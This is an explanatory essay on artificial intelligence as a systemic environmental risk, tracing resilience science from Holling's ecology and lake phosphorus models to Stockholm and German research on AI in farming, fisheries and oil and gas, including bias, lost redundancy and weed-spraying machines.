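# Artificial intelligence as a systemic risk: analyses from resilience and sustainability science

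## Resilience, slow change and systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads through connections and impairs the whole. The idea is familiar from banking, where one lender's failure can cause others to fail. Researchers who study how ecosystems and societies absorb shocks have applied it to artificial intelligence. Much of their work comes from two institutes in Stockholm. The Stockholm Resilience Centre is part of Stockholm University, and the Beijer Institute, which specializes in ecological economics, belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They worry that as people hand more decisions about farms, forests, fisheries, power grids and news to software, those decisions may grow more alike, systems that used to fail separately may begin to fail together, and practices may take hold that are hard to leave. This could happen even if no single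 AI system goes badly wrong.

Most of the concepts in this argument come from ecology, and the central one dates from 1973.

### Two meanings of resilience

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two properties that he thought ecologists were confusing. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, which is close to the everyday meaning of resilience. A system is more stable if it returns faster and with smaller swings. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. A system can be very resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

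Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the balsam fir of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s, and between outbreaks it was extremely rare. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. Budworm numbers then grow too fast for predators and parasites to control, the insects kill most of the mature fir, and their own population collapses. These swings make the system very unstable, but they also help the forest persist. Fir would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch, so the outbreaks maintain the mixture of trees, and the young fir that grows back feeds the next generation of budworm.

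Holling used cases like this to warn that a manager who aims for constancy, such as the largest steady catch from a fishery, might make extinction more likely. In the Great Lakes before 1930, intensive fishing of sturgeon, herring and whitefish brought a long run of high catches and then a sudden collapse. The stocks showed no sign of recovering after the fishing eased.

Two decades later, Holling gave the two properties their lasting names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). A ball at the bottom of a valley, with a second valley beyond the ridge, illustrates the difference. Engineering resilience is how hard the ball is to move and how fast it rolls back. Ecological resilience is how far a push can move it before it crosses the ridge and settles in the second valley. If the first valley slowly fills in, the ball stays in place, but each year a smaller push is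 enough to send it over the ridge.

Later writers extended the ecological meaning to people. The US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) describes a capacity of "complex systems of people and nature" to withstand disturbance without shifting into a different regime, or way of working. A fuller definition is now common in the field, in which a resilient system can absorb disturbance, adapt and keep its main functions. Such resilience is not always desirable, and in *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, Norström, Queiroz and colleagues (2025) count fossil fuel economies and industrial agriculture among the systems whose resistance to change does harm. They also distinguish resilience to one foreseeable disturbance, such as flooding in a city, from the general ability to handle surprises. A system can have the first without the second. In Nepal and Spain, for example, a narrow focus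 on fairly predictable fluctuations left rice farming vulnerable to longer-term changes.

### A lake that turns from clear to murky

Rain carries phosphorus from fertilizer and sewage into a lake, where it feeds algae. Some of it leaves through the outflow. The rest sinks into the sediment, and under the wrong conditions the sediment gives it back. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, use a compact model of this process:

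$$\frac{dX}{dt} = I - (s+h)X + rMR$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = sX - bM - rMR$$

$$R = \frac{X^q}{m^q + X^q}$$

Here *X* is the phosphorus in the water and *M* the phosphorus in the sediment, both in grams per square meter of lake, and *I* is the yearly input from the land. Each year phosphorus sinks out of the water at a rate *s* of 0.7 and flows out of the lake at a rate *h* of 0.15. Permanent burial removes it from the sediment at a rate *b* of only 0.001. The last term, *rMR*, is the return flow from sediment to water, with *r* at 0.019. Because the exponent *q* is 8, *R* rises steeply around a threshold. The return flow is near zero when the water holds little phosphorus and reaches half its maximum when *X* equals *m*, or 2.4 grams per square meter. More phosphorus in the water therefore releases more from the sediment, which adds still more to the water.

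Phosphorus in the water turns over in about fourteen months, while burial alone would take on the order of a thousand years to clear it from the sediment. The sediment is therefore the slow variable, meaning a quantity that changes over years, decades or longer and determines how the system responds to shocks. Suppose a lake starts with no phosphorus in its sediment and receives a steady 1.1 grams per square meter a year. In the model, the water stays clear for several centuries, and its phosphorus rises by less than a fifth. Phosphorus builds up in the sediment throughout this period, until the flow back into the water dominates and the water turns turbid. Someone who sampled only the water would have seen little cause for concern for most of that time.

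Such a turn is a regime shift, a large and lasting change in how a system works. In the model, the clear state disappears once the input exceeds about 1.00 gram per square meter a year. Just below that threshold, the water can hold steady at roughly 1.35 grams of phosphorus, but a tiny increase in input past it leaves only one steady level, near 5.4 grams, which is four times as high.

If the community around the lake cuts the input back to 0.9 grams, the level at which the water used to be clear, the lake stays murky because the sediment is now feeding the algae too. The murky state disappears only when the input falls below about 0.52 grams, so the community has to cut the input by nearly half. Between the two thresholds, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history. Scientists call this dependence hysteresis. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication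 of lakes*, complained that managers' failure to allow for it had confused efforts to restore over-fertilized lakes.

The model also links Holling's two kinds of resilience. Close to a threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so a loss of engineering resilience can be an early sign that ecological resilience is declining. One sign of this slower recovery is that successive measurements grow more alike. In the summer of 2015, researchers tested this on Peter Lake in Michigan, which they fertilized for four weeks to cause an algal bloom, and left neighboring Paul Lake untouched for comparison. They stopped fertilizing when the warning signs appeared. Batt and colleagues later analyzed sensor readings taken every five minutes and found that the gap between the two lakes on this measure had widened sharply, whether they used fine or coarse intervals. The bloom probably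 arose from interactions among algae and the small animals that graze on them, a different mechanism from the sediment loop, so the experiment supports the general idea of a warning sign more than this particular model.

Some historical cases suggest that real lakes can behave like this. Holling describes a reconstruction of a small crater lake in Italy that stayed unproductive for thousands of years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. The lake then changed abruptly, apparently because Roman engineers built the Via Cassia around 171 BC and slightly altered the flow of water. He also notes that lakes recovered gradually once they stopped receiving sewage, slowed by the nutrients in their sediment.

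Ecologists have proposed a second set of feedbacks for shallow lakes, in which the clear and murky states each reinforce themselves. In *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001), Scheffer explains that underwater plants keep a lake clear by holding down the sediment, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. Once the water is murky, plants get too little light to grow, waves and feeding fish stir up the bottom, and the fish eat the animals that eat algae.

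The feedbacks are real, but a large body of data counts against the two-state picture. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If there were two states, averages over several years should have sorted the lakes into two clusters. The clusters did not appear, and the link between nutrients and algae became smoother and stronger. With five-year averages, available for 99 of the lakes, nutrients accounted for over 80% of the variation. Where managers had removed fish to clear the water without also cutting nutrients, the water typically became murky again within five to ten years. Davidson and colleagues studied lakes with an average depth under three meters, whereas the sediment equations describe deep ones, so their result does not directly refute the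 model. They also accept that old phosphorus in the sediment, the slow variable, can delay recovery, and this delay is well supported. Ecologists still dispute how common sharp thresholds are, so these need to be demonstrated case by case.

### People, land and technology as one system

The slowest change affecting a lake may be in the soil around it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes Stephen Carpenter's model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which traces the lake's eutrophication to phosphorus that farmers have built up in the surrounding soil. The small amount that washes into the lake each year is enough to cause the problem, and Carpenter concluded that the damage is not reversible without substantial changes in how people manage the soil.

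Predicting the state of that lake requires knowing about fertilizer prices, farm advice and regulation as well as algae. The field therefore speaks of social-ecological systems, in which people, institutions, technology and ecosystems interact as one system. Technology's place in these systems is contested. The geoscientist Peter Haff has argued that the world's technical systems now follow dynamics of their own, largely beyond human direction. If he were right, advice about governing AI would be pointless. Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, agree that existing investments make large changes difficult, but they reject Haff's conclusion. Governments nonetheless banned CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. In their view, societies and technologies shape each other over time, which leaves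 room for political choice.

### When a risk is systemic

If one lake turns murky, the people around it may lose their fishery and drinking water. The loss is enormous for them, but lakes elsewhere are unaffected. If farmers across a region have followed the same fertilizer advice for decades, runoff has been building up in all their lakes, and several may turn murky within the same few years. Towns that might have sold each other water are then all short of it at once. This second case is systemic because the parts depend on one another or share a cause, which matters much more than the size of the first failure.

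Liu and Renn's *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (2025) traces how the use of the term "systemic risk" spread. In 2003 Kaufman and Scott defined it as the probability of a breakdown in an entire system, evident when the parts move together. In the same year the OECD applied the idea to infrastructure, health care and telecommunications. Liu and Renn report that researchers now broadly agree on the typical features, including feedback loops, effects out of proportion to their causes, tipping points and hysteresis. The lake has all of these features, which helps explain why the subject appealed to ecologists.

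*Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* defines systemic risk more strictly, as the risk that a large fraction of a system fails, and distinguishes two ways this can happen. An extreme event can strike many parts at once, or a few failures can cause others in a cascade. A single container ship, the Ever Given, set off a cascade when it blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021 and, as Norström and colleagues recall, disrupted supply chains around the world. If a ship of the same value had been destroyed by fire in the open ocean, its owners and insurers would have suffered a large loss, but hardly anyone else would have been affected.

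### Efficiency and spare capacity

One defense against such failures is redundancy, which means that several parts can perform the same function and so replace one another. Many species of fish graze on algae on coral reefs, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Diversity is essential for resilience to thrive* notes that if overfishing removes one species, the others can keep the algae in check.

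Redundancy costs money, though, and most of the time it looks like waste. Suppose a town needs two working water pumps at all times, and each pump is out of order 2% of the time. With only two pumps, the town runs short for a total of about fourteen days a year. A third pump cuts that to about ten hours. In an ordinary month the third pump contributes nothing, so a manager whose goal is the lowest monthly cost will sell it. These figures hold only if the pumps fail independently. If all three are in the same basement, one flood disables them all, so resilience researchers also want response diversity, meaning backups that react differently to the same disturbance.

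Norström and colleagues see the same tendency in communities, ecosystems and institutions, where unused capacities fade because short-term efficiency usually wins over preparedness. Sometimes the efficient practice itself destroys the capacity. Holling describes grasslands in eastern and southern Africa where wild herds grazed hard and then moved on. The bursts of grazing favored deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the pauses favored more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate cattle grazing. The productive grasses spread, and the land yielded more for a time. But once the deep-rooted grasses were gone, a drought that the grassland would previously have survived could turn it into shrubland.

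Tight control does not always end in collapse. Holling looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which have thrived while holding their body temperature in a narrow band close to the lethal limit. This control narrowed the range of internal temperatures they can survive to about 20°C, against about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals. Their metabolism also uses ten times as much energy. Efficiency and resilience can therefore coexist as long as the regulation keeps getting the resources it needs, but it is dangerous to take the gains from tight control while cutting the reserves that make it safe.

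### Planetary boundaries and Earth-system governance

In 2009 a group of researchers applied the same reasoning to the whole planet. They proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on human pressure within which the Earth should stay in the fairly stable condition that allowed civilizations to develop. The boundaries cover areas such as climate change, land use and the flow of phosphorus and nitrogen from fertilizer. People have now exceeded seven of them, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026). The seventh was ocean acidification, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Annual report 2025* (2026). A boundary is a judgment about safe distance, so crossing one does not mean that a regime shift has happened or will happen on a known date.

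Earth-system governance is the set of rules and institutions by which societies manage their effect on climate, oceans and the biosphere. Its main instruments are treaties, such as the Paris Agreement on climate and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global environmental and development targets they have agreed to. The Global Challenges Foundation blames a fragmented and weakly enforced system, in which separate bodies often handle climate, biodiversity and pollution. AI is arriving when the institutions that might catch a slow, spreading problem are already struggling.

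### Which kinds of AI matter

"AI" covers several technologies that could affect a place like the lake in different ways. A predictive model uses past data to estimate things such as next month's algae or the fertilizer dose that will maximize a field's yield. Automated control acts on such an estimate by opening a sluice gate or setting a fertilizer spreader, without a person approving each step. Recommender systems rank the posts, videos and news that people see, including what farmers and voters near the lake read about its condition. Language models write and summarize text, and a farmer may ask one how much to fertilize. Agents, which now mostly run on language models, pursue a goal through many steps and operate other software. An agent could read the soil data, order the fertilizer and book the contractor.

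Predictive models and automated control can alter an ecosystem quite directly, by changing doses, harvests and water flows. Recommender systems and language models can alter it indirectly, by influencing what people believe and decide, which makes the effect harder to measure. AI agents can act in either way, and so quickly that people have little time to notice a mistake.

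## How sustainability researchers came to study AI

The Stockholm researchers came to AI through a broader concern about algorithms. After an event in the city on October 4, 2015, the political scientist Victor Galaz and several colleagues drafted the Biosphere Code, a manifesto with seven principles for algorithms that affect the environment. Galaz holds posts at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and the Beijer Institute, and later led the Centre's research on AI. Next Nature's *The Biosphere Code Manifesto* (2015) argues that people have begun to notice how algorithms affect their own lives, but that the effects on the environment may be even greater and deserve public scrutiny.

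In Vice's *We need to control our algorithms before they destroy the environment*, Galaz pointed out that algorithms help decide where boats fish and then help assess the fish stock. If the two programs shared a flaw, a fishing ground could be emptied while the assessment still showed a healthy stock. The Biosphere Code manifesto took six months to write. Its writers included academics, artists, hackers, game developers and activists, who drew on the 2009 Oxford Principles, a proposed code for geoengineering research. Oxford Martin School's *The Biosphere Code Manifesto* (2015) lists among the contributors Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Resilience researchers and existential-risk researchers therefore had some contact from the beginning.

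Four years later, on October 15, 2019, the two Stockholm institutes and Princeton University launched a research program called AI, People & Planet in New York. Princeton University's *Princeton to take part in new U.S.-Swedish initiative on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists its themes, including systemic risks, disinformation, smart cities and the use of deep learning to study the biosphere. Google and Ericsson sent representatives to the launch. The Princeton sociologist Miguel Centeno thought AI had tremendous potential in farming but might also create "new unexpected risks". Galaz called for "planetary responsible AI", meaning AI that helps sustain a stable climate, biodiversity and living oceans instead of speeding up their decline.

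In an op-ed written while he was the Centre's deputy director, Galaz warned that oil and gas companies were turning to digital tools to cut costs. By one estimate, these tools could save oil producers about $150 billion a year. Lower costs can lead to more extraction, so AI could harm the climate even when it works as its buyers intended.

### Four risks

In 2021 Galaz and fourteen co-authors published *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*. They mapped the uptake of AI in farming, forestry and the management of marine resources. They also found that principles for ethical AI stressed social issues over environmental ones.

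That imbalance seems to have lasted. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) conclude that AI governance still tends to treat environmental protection as a side issue or a voluntary extra. They cite the European Union's AI Act, for which the European Parliament proposed stronger environmental provisions that negotiators weakened in the final round.

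In their 2021 paper, Galaz and his co-authors named four risks, including bias that leads to allocative harm, in which a system withholds resources or opportunities from some groups. For example, software trained on data from large industrial farms may give bad advice to a smallholder in another climate. They offered this as a hypothesis, but people who work on waste-sorting robots have since met a similar problem. A robotics researcher told Schön and colleagues that a model trained at one recycling plant had failed at another nearby.

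Unequal access was another concern. Large firms and rich countries can pay for data and computing power, while poorer communities often suffer more of the environmental harm. A food-security expert interviewed for the German assessment expected the gap to widen within countries as well as between them.

The paper's other two risks, cascading failures and a loss of resilience, come more directly from resilience science. Each AI system that links irrigation to weather data, machinery or logistics adds a connection through which a fault or cyberattack can spread. Resilience could be lost in the same way as in the example of the third water pump, with software that maximizes short-term output in place of the cost-cutting manager. This isn't inevitable, since the same software would protect spare capacity if a designer assigned it a value. Much depends on what buyers ask for, and AI makes it easier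 to pursue a narrow goal thoroughly.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers have documented biased models in many fields, but in 2021 cascades through ecosystems caused by AI were mostly a forecast. Four years later, Schön and colleagues still described large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI as unquantified. Their discussion of cascades relies heavily on the 2021 paper, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

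### The warning in *Dark Machines*

In *Dark Machines*, Galaz (2025) extended the argument from farms and fisheries to capital, cryptocurrency, misinformation and people's emotions about nature. The book's central claim is that it is "naïve and dangerous" to assume that technological change and a growing climate crisis will together benefit people and the planet. Technology companies, think tanks and policymakers who promote "AI for Good" often make that assumption. Galaz argues that AI may instead spread discrimination and misinformation while making people and ecosystems less resilient.

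He explained his motive in Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025). He found discussions of AI and sustainability "highly simplistic" because they lacked a view of the whole system, ignored power and politics, and left out the complexity of the living planet. He accepts that technical improvements such as energy-efficient models can reduce harm, but thinks governments will eventually need legal and economic measures. The book is a primer mainly for students and researchers, so its case relies more on existing studies than on new data.

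In May 2025, Galaz and other researchers proposed an "Earth alignment principle" for AI, aimed mainly at governments, in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Galaz told the Beijer Institute (2025) that without a clear direction, the spread of AI would continue to erode climate ambitions and social trust.

### A report on AI as a scientific tool

By then Galaz was also working with Google DeepMind on the more hopeful question of whether AI could help researchers understand sustainability problems. In mid-January 2025 more than 20 scientists met in Stockholm for a two-day workshop, "Seeing Earth through AI". The workshop led to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Google DeepMind. The report addressed the use of AI in research and deliberately left aside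 how companies and governments should apply it.

The editors chose eight issue areas and revised them with the participants. The areas were interconnected shocks, the Earth system, oceans, fresh water, nature's contributions to people, cities, science communication and collective decisions. Specialists wrote a chapter on each, while a smaller team surveyed the scientific literature.

The survey began with a database search for papers published between January 2020 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 21,648. Researchers checked the titles and abstracts of the 1,670 most cited papers by hand. An AI tool screened the other 19,978 and flagged 7,679 as probably relevant. Together, these steps yielded 8,504 papers. The team then ran a small language model on the abstracts to identify which AI methods each paper used, and it succeeded for 5,603 of them.

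Of those, 42% used classical machine learning (older statistical methods such as decision trees), 39% used deep learning designed for one narrow task, and only 19% used newer methods such as generative AI. The researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's categories 88% of the time. The split is therefore probably about right, but it leaves out a third of the collection and includes little of scientists' work since 2024 with newer language models and agents.

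The number of papers makes the report seem more solid than the survey can fully justify. Galaz and colleagues wanted only a broad picture of which methods researchers use, so they did not assess the quality of individual studies, and a paper counted the same whether its model worked well or badly. The 8,504 publications show that scientists are using AI widely, but the case that AI helps has to rest on the specialists' chapters.

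In one example from those chapters, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses classical machine learning to forecast harmful algal blooms in places such as Lake Erie. Its models combine water temperature, nutrients, wind and satellite readings, and the forecasts help officials issue health warnings and manage fisheries. In another example, from climate science, a neural network called ACE2 imitates a conventional model of the atmosphere but runs almost a hundred times faster and uses far less energy.

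The same chapters describe weaknesses that matter to anyone worried about regime shifts. Models can predict averages well and still miss extremes, because their training does not specifically penalize them for missing rare events. AI weather models have worked surprisingly well in climates warmer than those they were trained on, but their forecasts for these climates are too cold. City models usually learn from routine patterns such as traffic flows, but the future of cities looks less and less like the past. The chapter on interconnected shocks also finds that decision-makers rarely use AI openly in such crises, partly because they must act on incomplete information and make hard moral choices.

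The literature survey also gives some support to the 2021 paper's concern about unequal access. The United States appeared 2,548 times as a subject or as the home of a leading author, and China 2,286 times. The Maldives appeared twice, and Niger, whose population the United Nations expects to grow from 26 million to 56 million by 2054, did not appear. These figures describe who does the research and where, so they are only a rough guide to who can use the tools.

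Toward the end of the project, 15 to 23 authors rated each area from 1 to 5 for its data, the performance of its AI models and how easily people outside universities could use them. Collective decisions scored lowest on both data and performance. Galaz and colleagues urge caution about these ratings because they come only from the report's own authors, who often disagreed.

### How the warning and the opportunity fit together

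Galaz and colleagues conclude that responsible uses of AI in sustainability research are "an urgent necessity" and that AI is "an opportunity the world cannot afford to miss". These conclusions read oddly beside *Dark Machines*, which Galaz published the same year.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. The book covers AI as an industry and as part of farming, finance and the media, whereas the report covers AI as a tool for scientists. A research team could use AI to forecast blooms in a lake while AI on the surrounding farms made those blooms more likely. The book also criticizes the assumption that benefits will arrive by themselves. The report does not assume this and attaches conditions, including fairer access and a smaller environmental footprint. Galaz expressed both views in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Humanity needs to scale up the good AI solutions for our planet*,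 where he called AI "a huge experiment" that could do amazing things or cause damage.

*Dark Machines* and the report still place the burden of proof differently. A reader persuaded by *Dark Machines* would ask people who want to deploy AI to show that it will not do harm, whereas the report's language of necessity puts the pressure on those who hesitate. That language also goes beyond the evidence, because the survey did not measure benefits and the report's own chapter on risks treats AI's long-term effect on emissions as disputed.

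That chapter leaves out much of what was distinctive about the earlier work, including cascading failures and lost resilience. It covers AI's material footprint, biased or invented output, and gaps in data, and it repeats the 2021 paper's account of how bias arises. Its narrower question explains some of the omissions, and the authors say their list is incomplete. But someone who read only the 2025 report could easily miss why resilience researchers had worried about AI.

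### Google DeepMind's role

Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and the report's design. Two of its employees, Drew Purves and Claudia van der Salm, are among the 29 authors, and van der Salm also worked on the summary, conclusions and recommendations. Galaz, his co-editor Maria Schewenius and two other authors receive support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The report discloses all of these ties. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's public announcement, *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises*, quotes Purves as a contributor but omits both employees from its list of authors.

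None of this makes the findings false. Most of the authors work at universities and public institutes, and they describe their search in enough detail for others to criticize it. Some of their recommendations, such as compulsory environmental impact assessments and water-efficiency standards for cooling, would cost technology companies money. The partnership also did not stop Galaz from criticizing the industry in *Dark Machines*, which he published around the time of the workshop.

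But a company that develops AI helped to answer a question in which it has a commercial interest. The report's enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from people with no such tie. For instance, the chapter that Purves and van der Salm co-wrote calls DeepMind's use of AI to cool its data centers "a notable real-world success". That may well be right, but a careful reader would want an outside measurement.

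In October 2025, a month before the report's launch, the Stockholm Resilience Centre was seeking money for a further program, AI for the Living Planet. The concept note of the same name proposes an independent yearly assessment of AI in climate and sustainability work, along with standards for companies and governments. One of its opening questions is how AI is progressing in the sectors that matter most for the environment. The 2021 paper had already covered part of this question, but a single survey soon goes out of date. Regular measurement would probably be the program's most useful contribution, because researchers in the field have proposed many plausible mechanisms but gathered far less data.

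### A German attempt at a framework

Schön and colleagues tried to organize those mechanisms. Germany's research ministry funded their assessment, published in December 2025, as part of a project on the systemic and existential risks of AI. They found no established definition of systemic environmental risk, so they wrote one. They defined such risks as large-scale harms that cross from one sector to another and affect the climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other Earth-system processes. In their view, these harms come less from AI's own use of resources than from the interactions that begin when people build it into social, technical and ecological systems. The harms spread through indirect channels and feedback loops, and may be unequally distributed, hard to trace and irreversible.

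A data center that drew its cooling water from a lake would affect the lake directly, as would a power station that used the lake's water to generate the center's electricity. The assessment covers such effects in a separate chapter. Software that led every farm around the lake to use more fertilizer would cause systemic harm, even if it used almost no power. A more efficient chip would save water and electricity but would not reduce the farms' use of fertilizer.

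This definition is wider than the usual idea of systemic risk as a spreading failure. When AI helps an oil company stay profitable for longer, emissions may rise without anything failing. Schön and colleagues count this as systemic because it works indirectly, through prices and investment. Their definition therefore includes slow harms that a search for spreading failures would miss. The drawback is that almost any indirect effect of AI on the environment could qualify.

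The framework has three levels. The bottom level is the conditions in which companies develop AI, namely concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and technical opacity. These conditions feed seven mechanisms that amplify harm, including rebound effects, in which greater efficiency raises total use, and path dependence, in which earlier choices make alternatives harder to adopt. The top level is the resulting impacts, such as pollution, the loss of local knowledge and weaker resilience. The table follows one thread from each of the three case studies, as described by the experts Schön and colleagues interviewed.

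| Case | Condition | Amplifying mechanism | Feared impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and biodiversity | Money and data go mainly to wealthy countries and farmers | Models overlook local and little-used crops | Farmers forget traditional techniques and come to depend on the software |
| Oil and gas | Companies buy AI mainly to raise production | Lower costs keep fossil fuels competitive for longer | A slower move to other sources of energy |
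| Waste sorting | No standard covers the accuracy of the AI | Some plants put speed ahead of accuracy | Less valuable recycled material and fewer environmental benefits |

Impacts can also strengthen the conditions that produced them. Suppose a vendor promotes AI as the objective way to manage a fishery. As managers follow the AI's advice, the fishers' knowledge of the stock fades. The community then depends on the vendor, which gives the vendor more power and makes the AI seem to have been necessary all along. A policy that only made the software more accurate would leave most of this loop in place.

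This is a useful way to organize questions, but the evidence behind it is thin. Schön and colleagues carried out a narrative review, choosing sources for their relevance without a fixed protocol. One author selected the sources, and the team considered mainly work in English. They also interviewed six experts, two for each case, for 30 to 60 minutes. They built the interview questions around the framework and sorted the answers under its headings, so the interviews could illustrate it but could hardly have contradicted it. They acknowledge this and present the cases only as illustrations.

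In the oil and gas case, one expert said that AI had suggested three drilling sites to India's state oil company and that all three wells had been productive. This account does not include how many other sites the software had suggested elsewhere or how often geologists succeed without it. Both experts also acknowledged that AI helps companies find methane leaks, which reduces emissions, but the framework has no method for weighing the extra oil against the repaired leaks. That would require measuring production and leakage before and after companies adopted AI, and comparing the results with similar fields where they had not.

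## Automated decisions in farming, forestry and fisheries

Researchers have some of the before-and-after measurements for farming that they lack for oil and gas. On millions of acres of North American cropland, software now determines which plants a machine sprays, and weed scientists have tracked what happens to the fields in later years.

### One decision, from camera to soil

Most growers of soybeans, corn and cotton control weeds by spraying herbicide over the whole field. John Deere, the American farm machinery company, sells a system called See & Spray that sprays only where it detects a weed. Cameras on the sprayer's boom photograph the ground as the machine moves. A model trained on images of crops and weeds classifies the plants, and a computer opens the nozzle above any weed it finds. According to John Deere (2025), the system scans more than 2,500 square feet (about 230 square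 meters) a second, so no driver could approve each spray. The farmer's main choice is the sensitivity setting, which is chosen beforehand. On a high setting the machine sprays anything that might be a weed, and on a low one it sprays only the larger weeds.

A weed that the sprayer misses or fails to kill can shed seeds, and some of them will sprout in front of the same cameras a year later. The decision therefore runs in a loop, from camera to model to nozzle to field and back to the camera, and it can go wrong at any point. A soybean leaf may hide the weed, or the model may have been trained on too few pictures of that species. A farmer worried about costs may choose too low a setting, or the weed may have evolved resistance to the herbicide. The machine records the area it sprayed, which helps the farmer work out the cost, but its cameras cannot count the seeds left in the soil.

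When software only gives advice, a person decides whether to follow it. A phone app may recommend a dose of fertilizer, and a farmer who knows that one corner of the field floods every spring can ignore the advice there. This safeguard works only while the farmer knows enough to disagree.

In fisheries, automated decisions can also distort the data used to estimate fish stocks. If software directs boats to the densest shoals, their catches may stay high while the whole stock shrinks. An estimate based on those catches will then be too high. Galaz's warning about fishing algorithms involved two programs with a shared flaw, but this error could occur even if both worked as intended.

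### Where software acts and where it advises

Automatic spraying is growing quickly. John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported that the company's See & Spray system was used on just over one million acres that year. In 2025 the area passed five million acres, or about two million hectares. A company manager told PNW Ag Network that this total covered the United States and Canada and more than 1,000 machines. This is still small compared with the roughly 180 million acres that American farmers plant with corn and soybeans, but John Deere (2026) has since announced a new generation of the system for more crops and field conditions.

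The company reports that customers used 59% less herbicide on average in 2024 and nearly 50% less in 2025. The 2025 figure covers non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already come up, rather than residual ones, which stay in the soil and stop seedlings from emerging. Field trials by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2024), reported in *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*, also found average savings of 28% to 62% on herbicides applied after the crop had emerged, with weed control comparable to ordinary spraying. They stressed that this result depended on the machine's settings. Even the lower figure is a substantial environmental benefit, and it is better measured than most of the harms that critics of farm AI describe.

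*Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) reports that farm advisory services are increasingly adopting chatbots and other generative AI to answer questions on topics ranging from pests to commodity prices. *Scaling Agri Resilience* (Talekar, 2026) describes the expansion of Google's farm models, first built for India, to other countries and platforms. The availability of these tools is a poor measure of their influence, because farmers may not read or follow a chatbot's advice.

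The figures for forestry are much weaker. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, counted 1,114 companies developing AI, sensors or robots for farming, forestry and aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent sector, and investment was concentrated in China and the United States. The count is only a rough sign of interest, because a company can develop a product that few people use. Later evidence from forestry is more about opinions than use. Wood Central's *New Study Reveals How AI Could Help and Harm Global Forestry* describes research in which forestry professionals worried that agencies would train models on poor data and then trust the results when making important decisions about land. The research did not document damage to a forest.

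In fishing, the best-measured benefit of AI comes from surveillance. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and compared their locations with the positions that ships broadcast. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. Many may have been fishing legally, since not every boat has to broadcast its position, but coast guards can use the maps to decide where to look. Governments still have to decide whether to stop a boat or change a quota.

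### Three kinds of bias

A model can mislead its users even when its code has no errors. Galaz and his co-authors described three ways this could happen in farming, forestry and fisheries.

Training data bias arises when the data give a limited or skewed picture of the world. CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research institutes, gives an example from a mobile phone survey in East Africa. Farmers' use of new technology fell with distance from markets, as the researchers expected, but then rose sharply in the most remote areas. The rise appeared because the only people there who could afford phones were generally wealthier farmers, who could also afford the technology. A model trained on the survey would have learned that extreme remoteness encourages farmers to modernize. The researchers caught the error because the pattern looked odd, but they might have missed a subtler one.

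Wildlife data have similar gaps. A German biodiversity expert told Schön and colleagues that volunteers record birds mainly along roads and paths, which leaves large areas of the map blank. A model that treated the blanks as empty habitat could direct conservation money away from forests that nobody had visited. The same expert said fisheries data have gaps because countries and fishers who worry about quotas prefer not to publish everything. These distortions are real, but the claim that they could lead to bad decisions is an inference.

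Transfer context bias arises when people use a model built for one setting in another where it does not fit. Galaz and colleagues gave the example of software from large industrial farms being used on a smallholding. If the large farms irrigate and grow a single crop, the model may learn that more fertilizer reliably produces more grain. On a small, rain-fed plot of mixed maize and beans, the same amount of fertilizer could be wasted in a dry year, at the farmer's expense.

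*Western AI Models "Fail Spectacularly" in Farms and Forests Abroad* (Chandran, 2026) gives a real example of the mismatch from Kenya. The scientist Catherine Nakalembe had plenty of satellite images of the west of the country, but she could not use AI to map the crops because the available data did not cover local ones. Volunteers with cameras on their helmets collected more than five million pictures in two weeks, and Nakalembe used them to train software to recognize maize, beans and cassava. A farmer with a phone app would have had a harder time noticing the problem than Nakalembe, an expert who noticed it before anyone acted on a bad map.

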